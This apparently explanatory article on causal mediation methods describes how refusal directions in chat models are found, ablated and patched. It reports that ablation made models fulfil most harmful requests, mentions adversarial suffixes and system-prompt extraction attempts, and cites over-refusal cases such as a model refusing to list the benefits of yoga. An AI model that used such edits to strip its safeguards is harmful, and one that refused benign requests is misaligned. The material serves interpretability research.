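# Testing whether refusal or hedging causes an observed effect in language models, by ablation and weight edits

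## Why refusal and hedging have to be separated from other causes

Chat assistants built on large language models often deny things, decline requests or qualify their answers. Some of these replies occur because the model has no answer or nothing to report, and others come from a habit that developers trained into the model. Researchers try to distinguish these causes with ablation, which means removing part of a system to learn what it did. They locate the part of the model's internal activity that carries refusal or hedging, remove it, and measure the behaviour of interest again. Much of this work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which showed in 13 open chat models that erasing a single direction from the internal activations lowered refusal of harmful requests, and that adding it made the models refuse harmless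 ones.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the activity pattern for "ocean" into one of Anthropic's Claude models as it ran and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model answered: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Perhaps nothing in the model registered the insertion, and the pattern only primed it to mention the ocean. Or something did register the insertion, and a trained habit of denial produced the "no" anyway. Lindsey counts the case as a failure of introspection but leaves the second explanation open, since a "refusal impulse" could mask the introspective mechanism. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) gives that explanation some support. The Qwen model it tested answered "no" by default while layers 50 to 60, out of 64, carried a clear signal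 of the insertion. The signal weakened just before the output, but that alone doesn't show that refusal was the cause.

A model may also fail a knowledge question by abstaining when it could have answered correctly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) includes a multiple-choice question about what a vaccine vial monitor indicates. The answer key lists option B, but the model, after reinforcement learning that rewarded abstention, picked "I Don't Know". The paper presents this as correct behaviour, and it may be, but the model might have picked B if "I Don't Know" had not been an option. The transcript doesn't show whether it would have.

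Removing the option to abstain can help show whether a model that abstained knew the answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models that had chosen "Unknown" answered the same questions again without that choice and got about 66 per cent right, where guessing would give 50. The paper calls the abstentions "a bias rather than an inability", which seems too strong. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at even odds, a score of 66 per cent means that it knew a share $k$ with $k + (1-k)/2 = 0.66$, or about 32 per cent. By this rough estimate, the models did not know the answer in about two thirds of the cases where they had abstained. Their own explanations did not help separate bias from inability, because they called the question objectively unanswerable in 94.6 to 100 per cent of cases.

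Political neutrality is a third example. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has rewarded in training since early 2024, including answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. A neutral answer could come from a model with no political lean or from one that has a lean but reliably avoids expressing it.

### Refusal, hedging, abstention and deflection

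Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a certain minister was right to resign. "I would rather not comment on that" is a *refusal*, which means declining to do or answer what the user asked, whether or not the model could have. "Perhaps, though I am not certain" is *hedging*, which means answering in wording that weakens commitment. "I don't know; I have no information about this resignation" is *abstention*, which means declining because the model lacks the knowledge. A reply that explains how ministerial resignations work, without giving a verdict or saying that it won't give one, is a *deflection*, which means turning to something other than the question without openly declining.

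Unlike related behaviours, abstention is defined partly by its cause, which is missing knowledge. The words "I don't know" don't establish that cause, because a refusal can use the same phrase. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted refusals into those that give no reason, claim incapacity, cite the developer's policy, or call the request wrong. Their incapacity class includes missing tools and data, but also a claimed lack of emotions or subjective experience. "I can't" is sometimes an accurate description of the software and sometimes a stock phrase learned in training.

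Researchers define refusal and abstention differently, so their counts may not be comparable. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses "abstention" for any refusal to answer, whether the cause lies in the question, the model's knowledge or human values. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reserves "refusal" for requests that a model declines on safety or ethical grounds, which would exclude a trained denial of having thoughts. The grading instructions of *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions that models should not answer directly, imply that a hedged answer can count as abstention if it has enough caveats.

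Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, use the broad sense of abstention and built matched questions for each cause. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous unless the questioner specifies the 2006 film. A question about who wrote *Starlight Reverie* has no answer because the novel is fictional. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock raises a question of values. Under the narrower definition, only the question about the invented novel calls for abstention, while the lock request calls for refusal. Whether a model makes this distinction internally has to be tested. When Itai and colleagues pushed the activations along the direction for one cause, withholding also changed for the other causes.

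Deflection causes the most trouble in measurement. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, asked Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT for things such as its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The intact model openly refused 65 per cent of the time and deflected the other 35. They then disabled a set of internal features linked to this kind of question. The share of responses that a program counted as refusals, by searching for typical refusal phrases, fell from 100 to 35 per cent. An automated judge classed 40 per cent of the edited model's responses as refusals, 50 per cent as deflections and 10 per cent as neither. The model disclosed hardly more than before, as compliance rose by only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 5, with a confidence interval that included zero. The study used one model family and only 10 to 20 test prompts per category,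 so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the general problem remains that an edit can remove refusal phrases while the model still withholds the information.

Hedging needs its own measure for a similar reason. Anthropic scored refusals separately from replies that acknowledge opposing views through caveats or expressions of uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.1, the rates were 5 per cent for refusals and 46 per cent for these hedged replies, so counting only refusals would have missed nearly all the hedging. Refusals can also occur without hedging. Li and colleagues checked 77 refusals of harmful requests by hand, and neither the human annotators nor the automated judge found a hedge in any of them.

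### How post-training instils these habits

Developers first train a *base model* to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. This model will continue almost any kind of document. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. Preference optimisation, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form, takes two replies to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a scoring system rates them, and each update makes highly rated replies more likely.

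OpenAI's recipe for GPT-5 shows how declining enters. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, first had a model write replies with the safety policy in view, then fine-tuned on those replies with the policy text removed from the prompt, so that the behaviour no longer depended on seeing it. The examples cover full answers, high-level answers without operational detail, and refusals that offer an alternative. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

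$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $s$ scores safety and $h$ helpfulness, each between 0 and 1. A detailed but clearly unsafe answer has $s = 0$ and earns nothing however useful it is. A curt refusal is safe but scores low on $h$. A refusal with useful alternatives can earn a good deal, so the training favours replies that decline while handing over something else. For anyone who later wants to count refusals by their stock phrases, that is bad news.

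Models learn abstention from different data. In one method described by Wen and colleagues, researchers replace a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and fine-tune on the result. Models then admit ignorance more often, but they also decline questions they could have answered. Preference optimisation can reduce this over-abstention, though it can also cause it when the preference data favour abstaining. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes some tuned models as too cautious and others as still inventing answers. Political reserve comes from the character training already mentioned, which Anthropic described again in an update on its safeguards for the 2026 US midterm elections.

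The link to training is more speculative for denials of inner states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) hypothesizes that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts, and so suppresses reports that would otherwise be correct.

### The residual stream, directions and projections

To remove a habit from a model, researchers need to know where it could sit. A transformer, the architecture behind these models, first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Qwen3-4B, the main model of Itai and colleagues, has 36 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. The vector that a token carries through the stack is its *residual stream*, and every layer adds its output to it. Arditi and colleagues write the step for the token at position $i$ in layer $l$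 as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\!\left(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\right), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\!\left(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\right).$$

The attention output (Attn) brings in information from this token and earlier ones. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. All the parts read from and add to one vector, the residual stream, so a signal such as "decline this" can affect later layers only through that vector.

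A *direction* is a unit vector $\hat r$ in this space such that an activation's component along it tracks some behaviour or concept. A direction usually combines many coordinates, so no single coordinate stands for refusal. The *projection* of an activation $x$ on the direction is the number $\hat r^{\mathsf T} x$, which measures how far $x$ points that way, and the component along the direction is the vector $(\hat r^{\mathsf T} x)\,\hat r$. In two dimensions, with $\hat r = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $x = (2,\ 1)$, the projection is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$ and the component is $(1.2,\ 1.6)$. Subtracting the component from $x$ leaves $(0.8,\ -0.6)$, whose projection on $\hat r$ is zero.

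A direction of this kind can act as a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause produces some or all of its effect. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a request. The mediator could be an internal concept of toxicity or a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a demographic group.

### The test in outline

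To test whether refusal or hedging causes an effect, researchers measure the effect in the intact model, remove the refusal or hedging component, and measure the effect again. They also check that the edit changed nothing else that could account for the result.

"Effect" has to mean a difference between conditions. In the injected-thoughts case, it is how much more often the model reports a thought when one has been injected than when none has. If the edit makes "yes" more frequent by the same amount in both conditions, it has made the model more agreeable, and the result doesn't show whether the model notices injected thoughts. If the gap between the conditions widens, refusal was probably suppressing reports that depended on the injected thought. A cruder edit could also change the result by damaging the model's knowledge or its understanding of the question, so a final check for such damage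 is needed.

### Why prompts and base models are weaker tests

Telling the model not to refuse would take much less work than ablation or weight edits, but an instruction adds text to the prompt, and the model responds to all of it, including any hint about which answer the questioner hopes for. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues varied the wording around a question about injected concepts. With no background document, their Qwen-32B model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. A document on how a model might detect injections raised these to 0.8 and 39.9 per cent, which looks like the release of a suppressed ability, but a poetic document raised the probability of "yes" to 47 per cent with nothing injected. Under a vaguer form of the question, meaningless filler text raised accuracy from 68 to 84 per cent, as much as any informative document did.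 In Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy fell from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent with the same document that had helped Qwen. None of these prompts simply told the model to stop refusing, but the results show that a change of wording can affect much more than refusal.

Prompt tests can still be informative. The rerun without the "Unknown" option was informative because its questions had right answers, and willingness to reply cannot by itself raise a score above chance. When a model gives a yes-or-no report about itself, willingness to reply could explain the result unless the experimenter also controls what there is to report.

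Comparing a chat model with its base model doesn't isolate refusal either, because going back to the base model can remove the ability being tested along with the reluctance, and it also removes the chat format and the assistant's persona. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the base version of Gemma3-27B claimed an injected thought in 42.3 per cent of trials without an injection and in 39.5 to 41.7 per cent of trials with one at all but the highest strength, so it was not distinguishing between the two. Anyone who looked only at the injection trials would see "yes" about 40 per cent of the time in the base model and 10.8 per cent in the chat model, and might conclude that post-training had suppressed a real ability. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released a checkpoint from each training stage, reliable discrimination first appeared after DPO, the same stage at which false claims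 fell to about zero.

Researchers who control a model's training can make closer comparisons. Lindsey tested "helpful-only" variants of Claude, which share a base model with the public versions but had post-training designed to minimise refusals. That post-training also put less emphasis on honesty, and some of the variants often reported injected thoughts when there were none. Yuan and colleagues went further by training two models alike in architecture, data and amount of safety training, so that only the style of safety training differed. But both models still learned to decline, and hardly anyone outside a large developer could repeat the experiment. An ablation requires only the weights of one finished model, and it doesn't change the prompt or the training history.

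## Direct and indirect effects, and which of them an ablation measures

Epidemiologists worked out the definitions needed to interpret ablation results. Suppose a drug causes headaches, and patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. If treated patients recover more often, either the drug or the aspirin may be responsible. Robins and Greenland studied when an experiment can separate the direct effect of an exposure from the effect that passes through an intermediate variable, in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992). Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) uses the aspirin example and gives the definitions in the form that language model research later adopted.

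The treatment $X$ is the feature that the researcher varies between conditions, such as a mention of feelings in a question. It is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. The mediator $M$ is the strength of refusal or hedging inside the model, depending on which one the researcher is testing, and the outcome $Y$ is the behaviour that the researcher measures. The treatment can change $Y$ by changing $M$ or by some other route.

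### Four effects of one treatment

Each prompt produces a refusal strength $M(1)$ with the treatment and $M(0)$ without it. Write $Y(1, m)$ for the outcome when the treatment is present and the mediator has the value $m$, and $Y(0, m)$ for the outcome when the treatment is absent and the mediator has that same value. With $E$ for the average over prompts, the *total effect* is

$$\mathrm{TE} = E[Y(1, M(1))] - E[Y(0, M(0))].$$

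This is what an ordinary experiment measures, and it includes every route from treatment to outcome. The *controlled direct effect* fixes the mediator at one value for everyone:

$$\mathrm{CDE}(m) = E[Y(1, m)] - E[Y(0, m)].$$

In the drug trial, doctors would give all patients the same dose of aspirin, whether or not they received the drug. The *natural direct effect* lets the dose differ between patients but keeps each one's dose at its untreated level:

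$$\mathrm{NDE} = E[Y(1, M(0))] - E[Y(0, M(0))].$$

Each patient gets the drug and takes only as much aspirin as he would have taken without it. For the *natural indirect effect*, nobody gets the drug, and each patient takes the amount of aspirin that the drug would have led him to take:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = E[Y(0, M(1))] - E[Y(0, M(0))].$$

The indirect effect has no controlled version. An experimenter can block the route through the mediator by holding the mediator constant, but can't block the direct route this way because it contains no variable to hold constant.

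One of the two direct effects can be zero when the other is not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when he is given a drug, and the drug works on him only if he has taken aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on him is zero, because it is measured at the aspirin dose he takes when untreated, which is zero, but its controlled direct effect at a normal aspirin dose is not zero.

The names vary between fields. Robins and Greenland defined the "pure direct effect", and Pearl later kept their definition but renamed it the "natural direct effect" (Robins and Richardson, 2010, *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*).

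### Why the parts may not add up to the total

Take an invented case in which the treatment is a mention of feelings in the question, $M$ is the strength of refusal, and $Y$ is the number of denials in 100 replies, with

$$Y = 10 + 5X + 4M + 2XM.$$

Refusal strength is 0 without the mention and 5 with it. The formula gives the following numbers of denials:

| | $M = 0$ | $M = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings not mentioned ($X = 0$) | 10 | 30 |
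| Feelings mentioned ($X = 1$) | 15 | 45 |

The total effect is $45 - 10 = 35$. The natural direct effect is $15 - 10 = 5$ and the natural indirect effect is $30 - 10 = 20$, which add up to 25. The remaining 10 comes from the *interaction* term $2XM$, which means that refusal adds more denials when the question mentions feelings than when it doesn't. Neither effect includes this term, because $M$ stays at 0 in the direct effect and $X$ stays at 0 in the indirect effect.

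Pearl proved that, with or without interaction, the total effect equals the natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change, from treated to untreated. Here the reverse change keeps $M$ at 5 and removes the mention of feelings, which lowers denials from 45 to 30. The total is therefore $20 - (-15) = 35$. In a linear model without a product term, the direct effect of the reverse change would be the negative of the forward direct effect, so the total effect would equal the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

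Another way to make the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect is to measure the indirect effect with the treatment present, as $45 - 15 = 30$. The sum is then exact because $Y(1, M(0))$ is added in one effect and subtracted in the other. Epidemiologists call this version the total indirect effect, and they call the version measured from the untreated case the pure indirect effect. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (Ban, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses the total version for this reason. But this version assigns the whole interaction to the mediator by convention, so the assignment is not evidence about the model.

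It seems better to report the interaction separately, as VanderWeele's four-way decomposition does. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formulas. The first two parts are the controlled direct effect at a chosen reference value and the pure indirect effect. The other two are the *reference interaction*, which is the interaction at the refusal strength without treatment, and the *mediated interaction*, which is what the treatment adds to it by changing that strength. With 0 as the reference value, the example splits into $5 + 20 + 0 + 10$, in that order. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue that mediated interaction can carry useful information, although statisticians often regard it as a nuisance. In the example, a researcher would learn from it that refusal matters more for questions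 about feelings than for others.

### Copying a component from one run into another

Natural effects are hard to measure in people. Doctors can't observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment without treating him, and then he is no longer untreated. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, which puts each person through both conditions, cannot separate direct and indirect effects without special assumptions. Natural effects involve "cross-world" quantities, which combine what happens to one person under two incompatible conditions, and Naimi (2014) gives this as one reason they are difficult to interpret.

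A language model can process the same prompt repeatedly without earlier runs affecting later ones. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this to measure natural effects for individual *neurons* (single coordinates of the model's internal vectors) and *attention heads* (the separate units of the attention step). They studied gender bias, mainly in versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of about 0.14. The treatment replaced "nurse" with "man", which raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 92.6.

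To find a neuron's natural indirect effect, they ran the sentence with "man" and recorded the neuron's activation at that word. They then ran the sentence with "nurse" and overwrote the same neuron with the recorded value. Any change in the ratio had to come through that neuron, since the input was still the untreated sentence. For the natural direct effect they did the opposite, running the sentence with "man" while holding the neuron at its value from "nurse". Interpretability researchers now call this kind of copying *patching*. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied it to grammar in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. They changed a subject such as "author" to "authors" and looked for the neurons that carried the change to the verb.

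Vig and colleagues also found that the size of an indirect effect depends on how many components the researcher copies at once. In the small version of GPT-2, the neurons' separate indirect effects added up to 4.0, but copying all the neurons together gave 112.3. A small effect for one neuron therefore doesn't show that its group is unimportant. The same should apply to refusal if several directions carry it. The effects of attention heads were more independent, and copying 10 of the model's 144 heads had as much effect as copying all of them.

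For attention heads, Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects came close to summing to the total effect, which surprised them because the model is highly nonlinear. They attributed this to a lack of interaction, since the indirect effect was about the same with or without the treatment (a line fitted through the paired values had a slope of 1.04 and an $R^2$ of 0.78). I would not expect the effects to sum this closely for refusal.

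 A refusal tends to replace the whole answer, so it can hide whatever else the treatment would have changed, and that is an interaction.

Patching works for a refusal direction too. Let $x$ be an activation in the untreated run and $x'$ the activation at the same layer and token in the treated run. The patched activation is

$$x + (\hat r^{\mathsf T} x' - \hat r^{\mathsf T} x)\,\hat r,$$

which has the treated run's projection on $\hat r$ and keeps the rest of the untreated activation. This requires the tokens of the two runs to correspond. Vig and colleagues kept only professions that GPT-2 reads as a single token, which made the matching easy. Once two runs begin to write different replies, no natural match remains between their tokens. Patching therefore suits outcomes such as the probability of "yes" as the next word better than it suits long free-text answers.

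### What an ablation holds fixed

Directional ablation sets the projection on the refusal direction to zero at every edited position, whatever the prompt, and copies nothing between runs. In the notation above, $M = 0$ with and without the treatment. The difference in outcome between treated and untreated prompts in the edited model is therefore the controlled direct effect at zero, $\mathrm{CDE}(0)$.

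In the invented case this is 5, the same as the natural direct effect, but only because refusal strength was 0 without the treatment. Suppose instead that ordinary questions produce a refusal strength of 1. The intact model then gives 14 denials without the mention of feelings and 45 with it, a total effect of 31. The natural direct effect, which holds refusal strength $M$ at 1, is $21 - 14 = 7$, while the ablation still gives $15 - 10 = 5$. The difference of 2 is the reference interaction.

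Pearl makes the same distinction for the drug. If a manufacturer removes the headaches that the drug causes, patients still get headaches for other reasons. Similarly, patching the untreated refusal component into the treated run removes only the refusal that the treatment caused, while ablation also removes the refusal that the model would have shown anyway.

The direct effect can also depend on the value at which the edit fixes the mediator. In the example, $\mathrm{CDE}(m) = 5 + 2m$, so the direct effect is 5 at zero, 10 at a refusal strength of 2.5 and 15 at full strength. Mueller and colleagues list the replacement values researchers use, including zero, an average over many inputs and the value from another input. Two studies could edit the same direction in the same model and report different direct effects because they fixed the direction at different values.

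A controlled direct effect also needs both conditions in the edited model. Some studies might compare only the treated prompts before and after the edit, which in the example gives $45 - 15 = 30$. That difference measures how many denials refusal contributes on questions about feelings. It doesn't explain how the treatment works, since refusal might contribute just as many on other questions. The label "indirect effect" can hide this distinction because its definitions differ. Mueller and colleagues' general formula compares the outcome at the mediator's natural value with the outcome at any alternative value, so it covers a one-condition ablation. Under Pearl's definition, the alternative must be the value the mediator takes in the other condition.

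With both conditions in hand, the ablation does estimate something that Robins and Greenland recommended. When exposure and intermediate interact, they wrote, a trial that blocks the intermediate can't separate direct from indirect effects, but it can still show what fraction of the exposure-induced disease such control would prevent. For refusal, that fraction is

$$\frac{\mathrm{TE} - \mathrm{CDE}(0)}{\mathrm{TE}}.$$

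In the original example, removing refusal would eliminate $30/35$, or 86 per cent, of the total effect. The natural indirect effect is only $20/35$, or 57 per cent, of the total, so it would be wrong to say that 86 per cent of the effect passes through refusal alone.

### A change in level and a change in the gap

Suppose the intact model reports an inner state in 10 per cent of untreated trials and 40 per cent of treated ones, a gap of 30 points. If the edited model reports it in 55 and 60 per cent respectively, the gap has shrunk to 5 points. This suggests mediation, meaning that the treatment raised reports mostly by weakening refusal and so has little effect once refusal is removed from both conditions.

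If the edited model instead gives 40 and 70 per cent, reports have risen by 30 points in both conditions and the gap is still 30 points. Refusal lowered the number of reports, but it didn't mediate the treatment's effect.

Ablating refusal can also widen the gap, say to 20 and 80 per cent. Refusal was then suppressing the effect, which could happen in two ways. The treatment may provoke refusal, so that the indirect effect works against the direct one. Or refusal may be equally strong in both conditions and block reports that the treatment would otherwise produce. In the second case refusal is not a mediator, because the treatment doesn't change it, so the natural indirect effect is zero and the whole change in the gap is interaction. A trained habit of denying injected thoughts could work like this, and refusal would still be masking an ability.

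Ablating the refusal direction can remove a treatment's effect even if the direction doesn't mediate it, because the treatment may interact with the direction. An ablation alone therefore does not establish mediation. Researchers can check for mediation by measuring the projection on the refusal direction in the intact model, with and without the treatment. If the projection is the same in both conditions on each prompt, the treatment's effect can't pass through it. If it differs, patching can show how much of the effect is due to that difference.

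These comparisons need more data than estimating a single rate does, because the change in the gap combines the sampling error of four rates. With 100 independent replies in each condition of each model, the standard error is about 9 points when the gap falls from 30 points to 5. That is enough data to distinguish this change from sampling noise, but not a fall from 30 to 20.

### Ceilings and the choice of scale

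If an edit raises the untreated reporting rate to 95 per cent, the treated rate can be at most 5 points higher, however strong the treatment still is. The gap between the two rates would then shrink because neither can exceed 100 per cent, but this would look like mediation. The same problem occurs near zero, where a strong tendency to refuse can keep both rates so low that no difference shows.

Odds are less cramped near the ends. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so a rate of 40 per cent has odds of 40 to 60. Dividing the treated odds by the untreated odds gives the odds ratio, and its logarithm is the difference in log-odds. This scale fits language models well, because they compute a score for each possible next token, and the difference between two scores is the log-odds of one token against the other. The cases above, with one more near the ceiling, compare as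 follows:

| Model | Untreated | Treated | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10% | 40% | 30 | 6.0 |
| Edited, gap closes | 55% | 60% | 5 | 1.2 |
| Edited, both rates rise equally | 40% | 70% | 30 | 3.5 |
| Edited, gap widens | 20% | 80% | 60 | 16.0 |
| Edited, near the ceiling | 80% | 96% | 16 | 6.0 |

Near the ceiling, the gap falls by almost half while the odds ratio stays the same. When both rates rise equally, refusal mediates none of the effect in percentage points, but the effect in log-odds shrinks by about 30 per cent, so another researcher could report partial mediation from the same data. Both scales are valid, but a researcher who picks one after seeing the results can choose the conclusion. The evidence for mediation is much stronger when the gap closes on both scales, as it does when the rates are 55 and 60 per cent.

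Ban and colleagues found an effect that counting answers would have missed. They asked six models whether one sentence follows from another. "Mia and Lin laughed" implies that Mia laughed, but "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" leaves open whether Mia pushed one by herself. In five of the six models, changing the verb phrase to the ambiguous kind significantly raised the odds of the answer "does not follow". In one of them, the average increase was 0.856 in log-odds, or a factor of about 2.4. These increases were too small to change the models' answers, and in practically every case of both kinds the models answered that the conclusion follows.

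Log-odds are infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 100 per cent. Sampled replies often produce such rates when the underlying probability is close to 0 or 1. Reading the model's probability for "yes" directly avoids this problem.

### Why discarding refused answers does not remove refusal

Discarding the replies in which the model refused and comparing the rest takes less work than ablation. But this selects replies by a variable that the treatment may have changed, which can make an effect appear where none exists.

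In a hypothetical quiz of 100 questions, half are easy and half are hard. When the model answers, it gets 90 per cent of the easy ones and 30 per cent of the hard ones right, for a score of 60 per cent. The treatment, a warning that the topic is sensitive, makes the model refuse 40 of the hard questions but does not change what it says when it answers. It now answers 50 easy questions and 10 hard ones, and gets 48 of those 60 right, or 80 per cent. Dropping the refusals from the data therefore makes the warning seem to raise accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent. Counting them as wrong answers gives 48 per cent and makes the warning seem harmful. An ablation that removed only refusal would make the model answer all 100 questions and score 60 per cent, with or without the warning.

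Robins and Greenland warned that adjusting for the intermediate variable, then the most common way to estimate direct effects, can give biased results. Dropping refusals from the analysis is a crude adjustment of this kind, because it keeps only the cases where $M$ happened to be low. Ablation instead sets $M$ to a low value in every case.

Medical trials face a similar problem when patients die of something else before the outcome being studied can occur. Robins and Richardson describe a solution that Robins proposed in 1986, which is to compare only people who would have survived under either treatment. Researchers can't tell which patients belong to that group, but they can give a model every question in both conditions and keep the ones it answers both times. In the quiz, the model answers the same 60 questions with and without the warning and scores 80 per cent on them in both conditions,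 so the false effect disappears. But the comparison leaves out the 40 questions that the warning made the model refuse, which are the ones researchers most need to know about when testing refusal.

A filter that removes refusals also lets through deflections and answers that refusal has only made vaguer or shorter. If the treatment strengthens refusal, refusal will have affected the remaining treated replies more than the remaining untreated ones.

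## Finding a refusal direction and testing that refusal depends on it

To remove refusal from a model's activations, researchers first have to find the direction that represents it. They usually compute the *difference in means*, which is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set. This gives a separate vector for every layer and token position, so they also have to choose one and show that refusal depends on it.

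### From two sets of prompts to one direction

Arditi and colleagues contrasted requests that chat models normally refuse with everyday instructions such as "Describe two benefits of going to college". They used 128 prompts of each kind to compute candidate directions and another 32 of each to choose among them. The final tests used different prompts.

A chat model receives each instruction inside a template, a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. Arditi and colleagues read the activations at the template tokens that follow the instruction. At that point the model has processed the whole request but hasn't begun to reply. These tokens are also the same for every prompt, so the word at that position can't explain a difference between the sets. For token position $i$ and layer $l$, the calculation is

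$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmful}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmless}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}.$$

Averaging smooths out whatever varies from prompt to prompt within a set, such as the topic, and subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common. In two dimensions, if the average is $(5,\ 3)$ on the harmful prompts and $(2,\ -1)$ on the harmless ones, the difference is $(3,\ 4)$. Dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit vector $(0.6,\ 0.8)$.

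Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the instruction, which gives 160 candidate directions, one for each pair of layer and token. Generating full replies to test each one would take a long time, so Arditi and colleagues instead measured the log-odds that the model's first token is one that typically opens its refusals, such as the "I" in "I cannot". A value above zero means the model is more likely than not to start with one of these tokens.

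They chose the candidate whose removal gave the lowest average log-odds on the harmful validation prompts. Adding the same candidate had to raise the average above zero on harmless prompts, and removing it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts almost unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction that close to the output might represent the word "I" itself, in which case removing it would only stop the model from opening with "I cannot".

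This procedure picks the best of many candidates but doesn't show that the others are useless. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and think their method of extracting the direction is probably not optimal.

### Removal and addition

The 13 chat models in the main experiments came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The intact models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction ablated at every layer and token, they refused far fewer, and a separate safety classifier judged more of the replies unsafe. Arditi and colleagues also tested the opposite by adding the difference vector at one layer while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

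From these two tests they concluded that the direction is necessary for refusal, in the sense that refusal drops without it, and sufficient, in the sense that adding it produces refusal. The tests don't show that it is the only such direction, and the strength of the evidence varies between models. On the harmless validation prompts, adding the direction raised the average log-odds of refusal to 7.7 in Llama-3 8B but only to 0.13 in Llama-3 70B, which corresponds to a refusal probability of about 53 per cent.

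Removal was also less complete than the headline result suggests. Arditi and colleagues gave the edited models 159 harmful requests, with and without each model's default system prompt, and a classifier counted how many the model fulfilled:

| Edited model | Without system prompt | With default system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 79.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 74.8% | 79.2% |
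| Qwen 72B | 79.2% | 78.0% |

The Llama-2 system prompt instructs the model to be safe, while Qwen's only describes it as a helpful assistant. This wording doesn't explain the whole difference between the models, because the Llama-2 prompt had little effect on the edited Qwen models. Llama-2 70B with its default prompt still withheld almost everything after the edit, so a mediation test in that setting would not show how the model behaves without refusal.

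A claim that the refusal direction mediates refusal needs evidence that the activations' component along it changes when refusal changes for other reasons. Forcing the component up or down doesn't show this. Arditi and colleagues tested it in Qwen 1.8B with 128 requests that the model refused. When they appended a string optimised to stop refusals, the activations' similarity to the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless prompts. With a random string of the same length, it stayed high. The test covered only one optimised string in one small model.

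They also warn that they don't know what the direction represents. It might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, or something that has no simple name.

### Does the direction carry refusal or harmfulness?

The prompts themselves create this ambiguity. Suppose that an activation contains a harmfulness signal $h$ along a unit vector $u$ and a refusal signal $s$ along a unit vector $v$. The difference in means is then

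$$r = (\bar h_{1} - \bar h_{0})\,u + (\bar s_{1} - \bar s_{0})\,v,$$

where the bars are averages, 1 marks the harmful set and 0 the harmless set. If the model refuses every harmful prompt and accepts every harmless one, both brackets can be large, and more prompts of the same kind won't separate them. Researchers need cases where harm and refusal come apart, such as a harmless question that the model refuses because it contains the word "kill".

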